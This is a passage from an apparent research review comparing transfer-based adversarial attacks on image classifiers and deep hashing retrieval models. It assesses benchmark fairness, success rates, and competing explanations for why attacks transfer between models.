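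Several newer attacks failed to beat older ones under these common settings. The untargeted attack VMI-FGSM had an average success rate of 52.7%, compared with 36.3% for AI-FGTM and 39.9% for AdaMSI-FGM, which are both newer. Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute such cases to unfair comparisons in earlier papers, which often left out strong baselines.

The table compares their targeted success rates for gradient attacks and generators, averaged over the seven hidden models without defences.

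| Targeted attack on classifiers | How it works | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 300 gradient steps that raise the target class's output | 14.6 |
| AIM | generator | 28.7 |
| TTP | generator | 36.6 |
| M3D | generator trained with two discriminators | 61.9 |
| L2T | gradient steps on images with learned transformations | 77.6 |

On classifiers, all three generators beat the plain gradient attack but lost to a gradient attack with well-chosen image transformations. In hashing, ProS-GAN transferred better than DHTA, a gradient attack that uses no transformations, noise or momentum. The classifier results suggest that a better gradient attack could match or beat ProS-GAN, but no experiment described here tests this on hashing models under the same perturbation limit.

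Wang, Ge and colleagues warn that comparing different categories of attack can mislead, because an attacker can combine methods, as TTA-GAN does by training a generator on transformed images. They recommend comparing attacks within a category and then checking how well different categories work together. They also ask researchers to report how much computation an attack needs and to save the changed images as ordinary files before testing them, since an attacker has to upload a file.

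By these standards, NAG has the fairest transfer comparison among the targeted attacks on hashing. Xiao and Wang ran several gradient attacks with the same limit on pixel changes on the same six networks, and named every surrogate. Their abstract reports an improvement of about 1.2 to 3 times, but this overstates the gain for image pairs that start far apart, where NAG succeeded less than 2% of the time. The ProS-GAN paper names its surrogates and gives clean baselines, but its attacks did not share a pixel limit. Huang and Shen's paper and *DiffHash* state a common limit but don't name the surrogate, so readers can't tell from their tables how much weaker an attack becomes on a hidden model.

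### Why some attacks transfer

The UTAP paper proposed that hashing models share hash centres. Every CSQ model gives class i the same row of the Hadamard matrix, so bit j separates the same two groups of classes in every model. Two networks trained to make the same separation may well respond to similar changes in an image, so an attack on one could plausibly transfer to the other.

Changing the code length is a poor test of the idea that attacks transfer well between models with the same hash centres. The usual construction doubles a Hadamard matrix by placing copies of it side by side, so each of the first 32 rows of the 64-bit matrix is a 32-bit row written twice. With only 28 people, each centre in UTAP's 64-bit CSQ model was therefore a centre from its 32-bit model repeated, and good transfer between the two models fits the idea.

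UTAP's transfer from HashNet to CSQ is stronger evidence against shared centres as the explanation, because HashNet has no preassigned centres. The ProS-GAN experiments also support this conclusion, since DPSH has no preassigned centres either and the generator's images still had some effect on every new backbone. Shared centres may help attacks transfer between CSQ models, but they cannot be the general cause of transfer.

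Another explanation is that different backbones learn similar features for the same class. This fits the backbone's importance in the UTAP tests and the easy transfer between code lengths. Wang, Ge and colleagues make a similar argument for classifiers, concluding that targeted attacks on intermediate features consistently transfer better than attacks on final outputs because intermediate features carry more semantic information that different architectures share.

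Their results only partly support this. One feature-based attack, CFM, succeeded 37.7% of the time on average, far above the 14.8% and 14.5% of the two output-based attacks. The other two methods they count as feature-based reached only 11.6% and 13.3%. CFM also mixes in features from other images, which keeps it from overfitting to the surrogate, so the mixing may matter more than the choice of layer.

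Overfitting to the surrogate is the best-supported explanation for DHTA's failures. In the classifier benchmark, a plain iterative attack fooled its surrogate on 99.6% of images but fooled the seven undefended hidden models on only 7.5% to 36.5%. Averaging gradients over slightly different versions of the image raised the rates on the hidden models considerably. NAG's random noise works in much the same way, and training ProS-GAN's generator on many images probably does too.

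Part of ProS-GAN's lead may come from its larger image changes, which averaged 4.8 on NUS-WIDE, compared with 2.0 for DHTA. Wang and colleagues could have checked this with their 100-step version of DHTA, which changed images by 6.6 and scored nearly as well as the generator in the white-box test, but they report transfer results only for the 2,000-step version.
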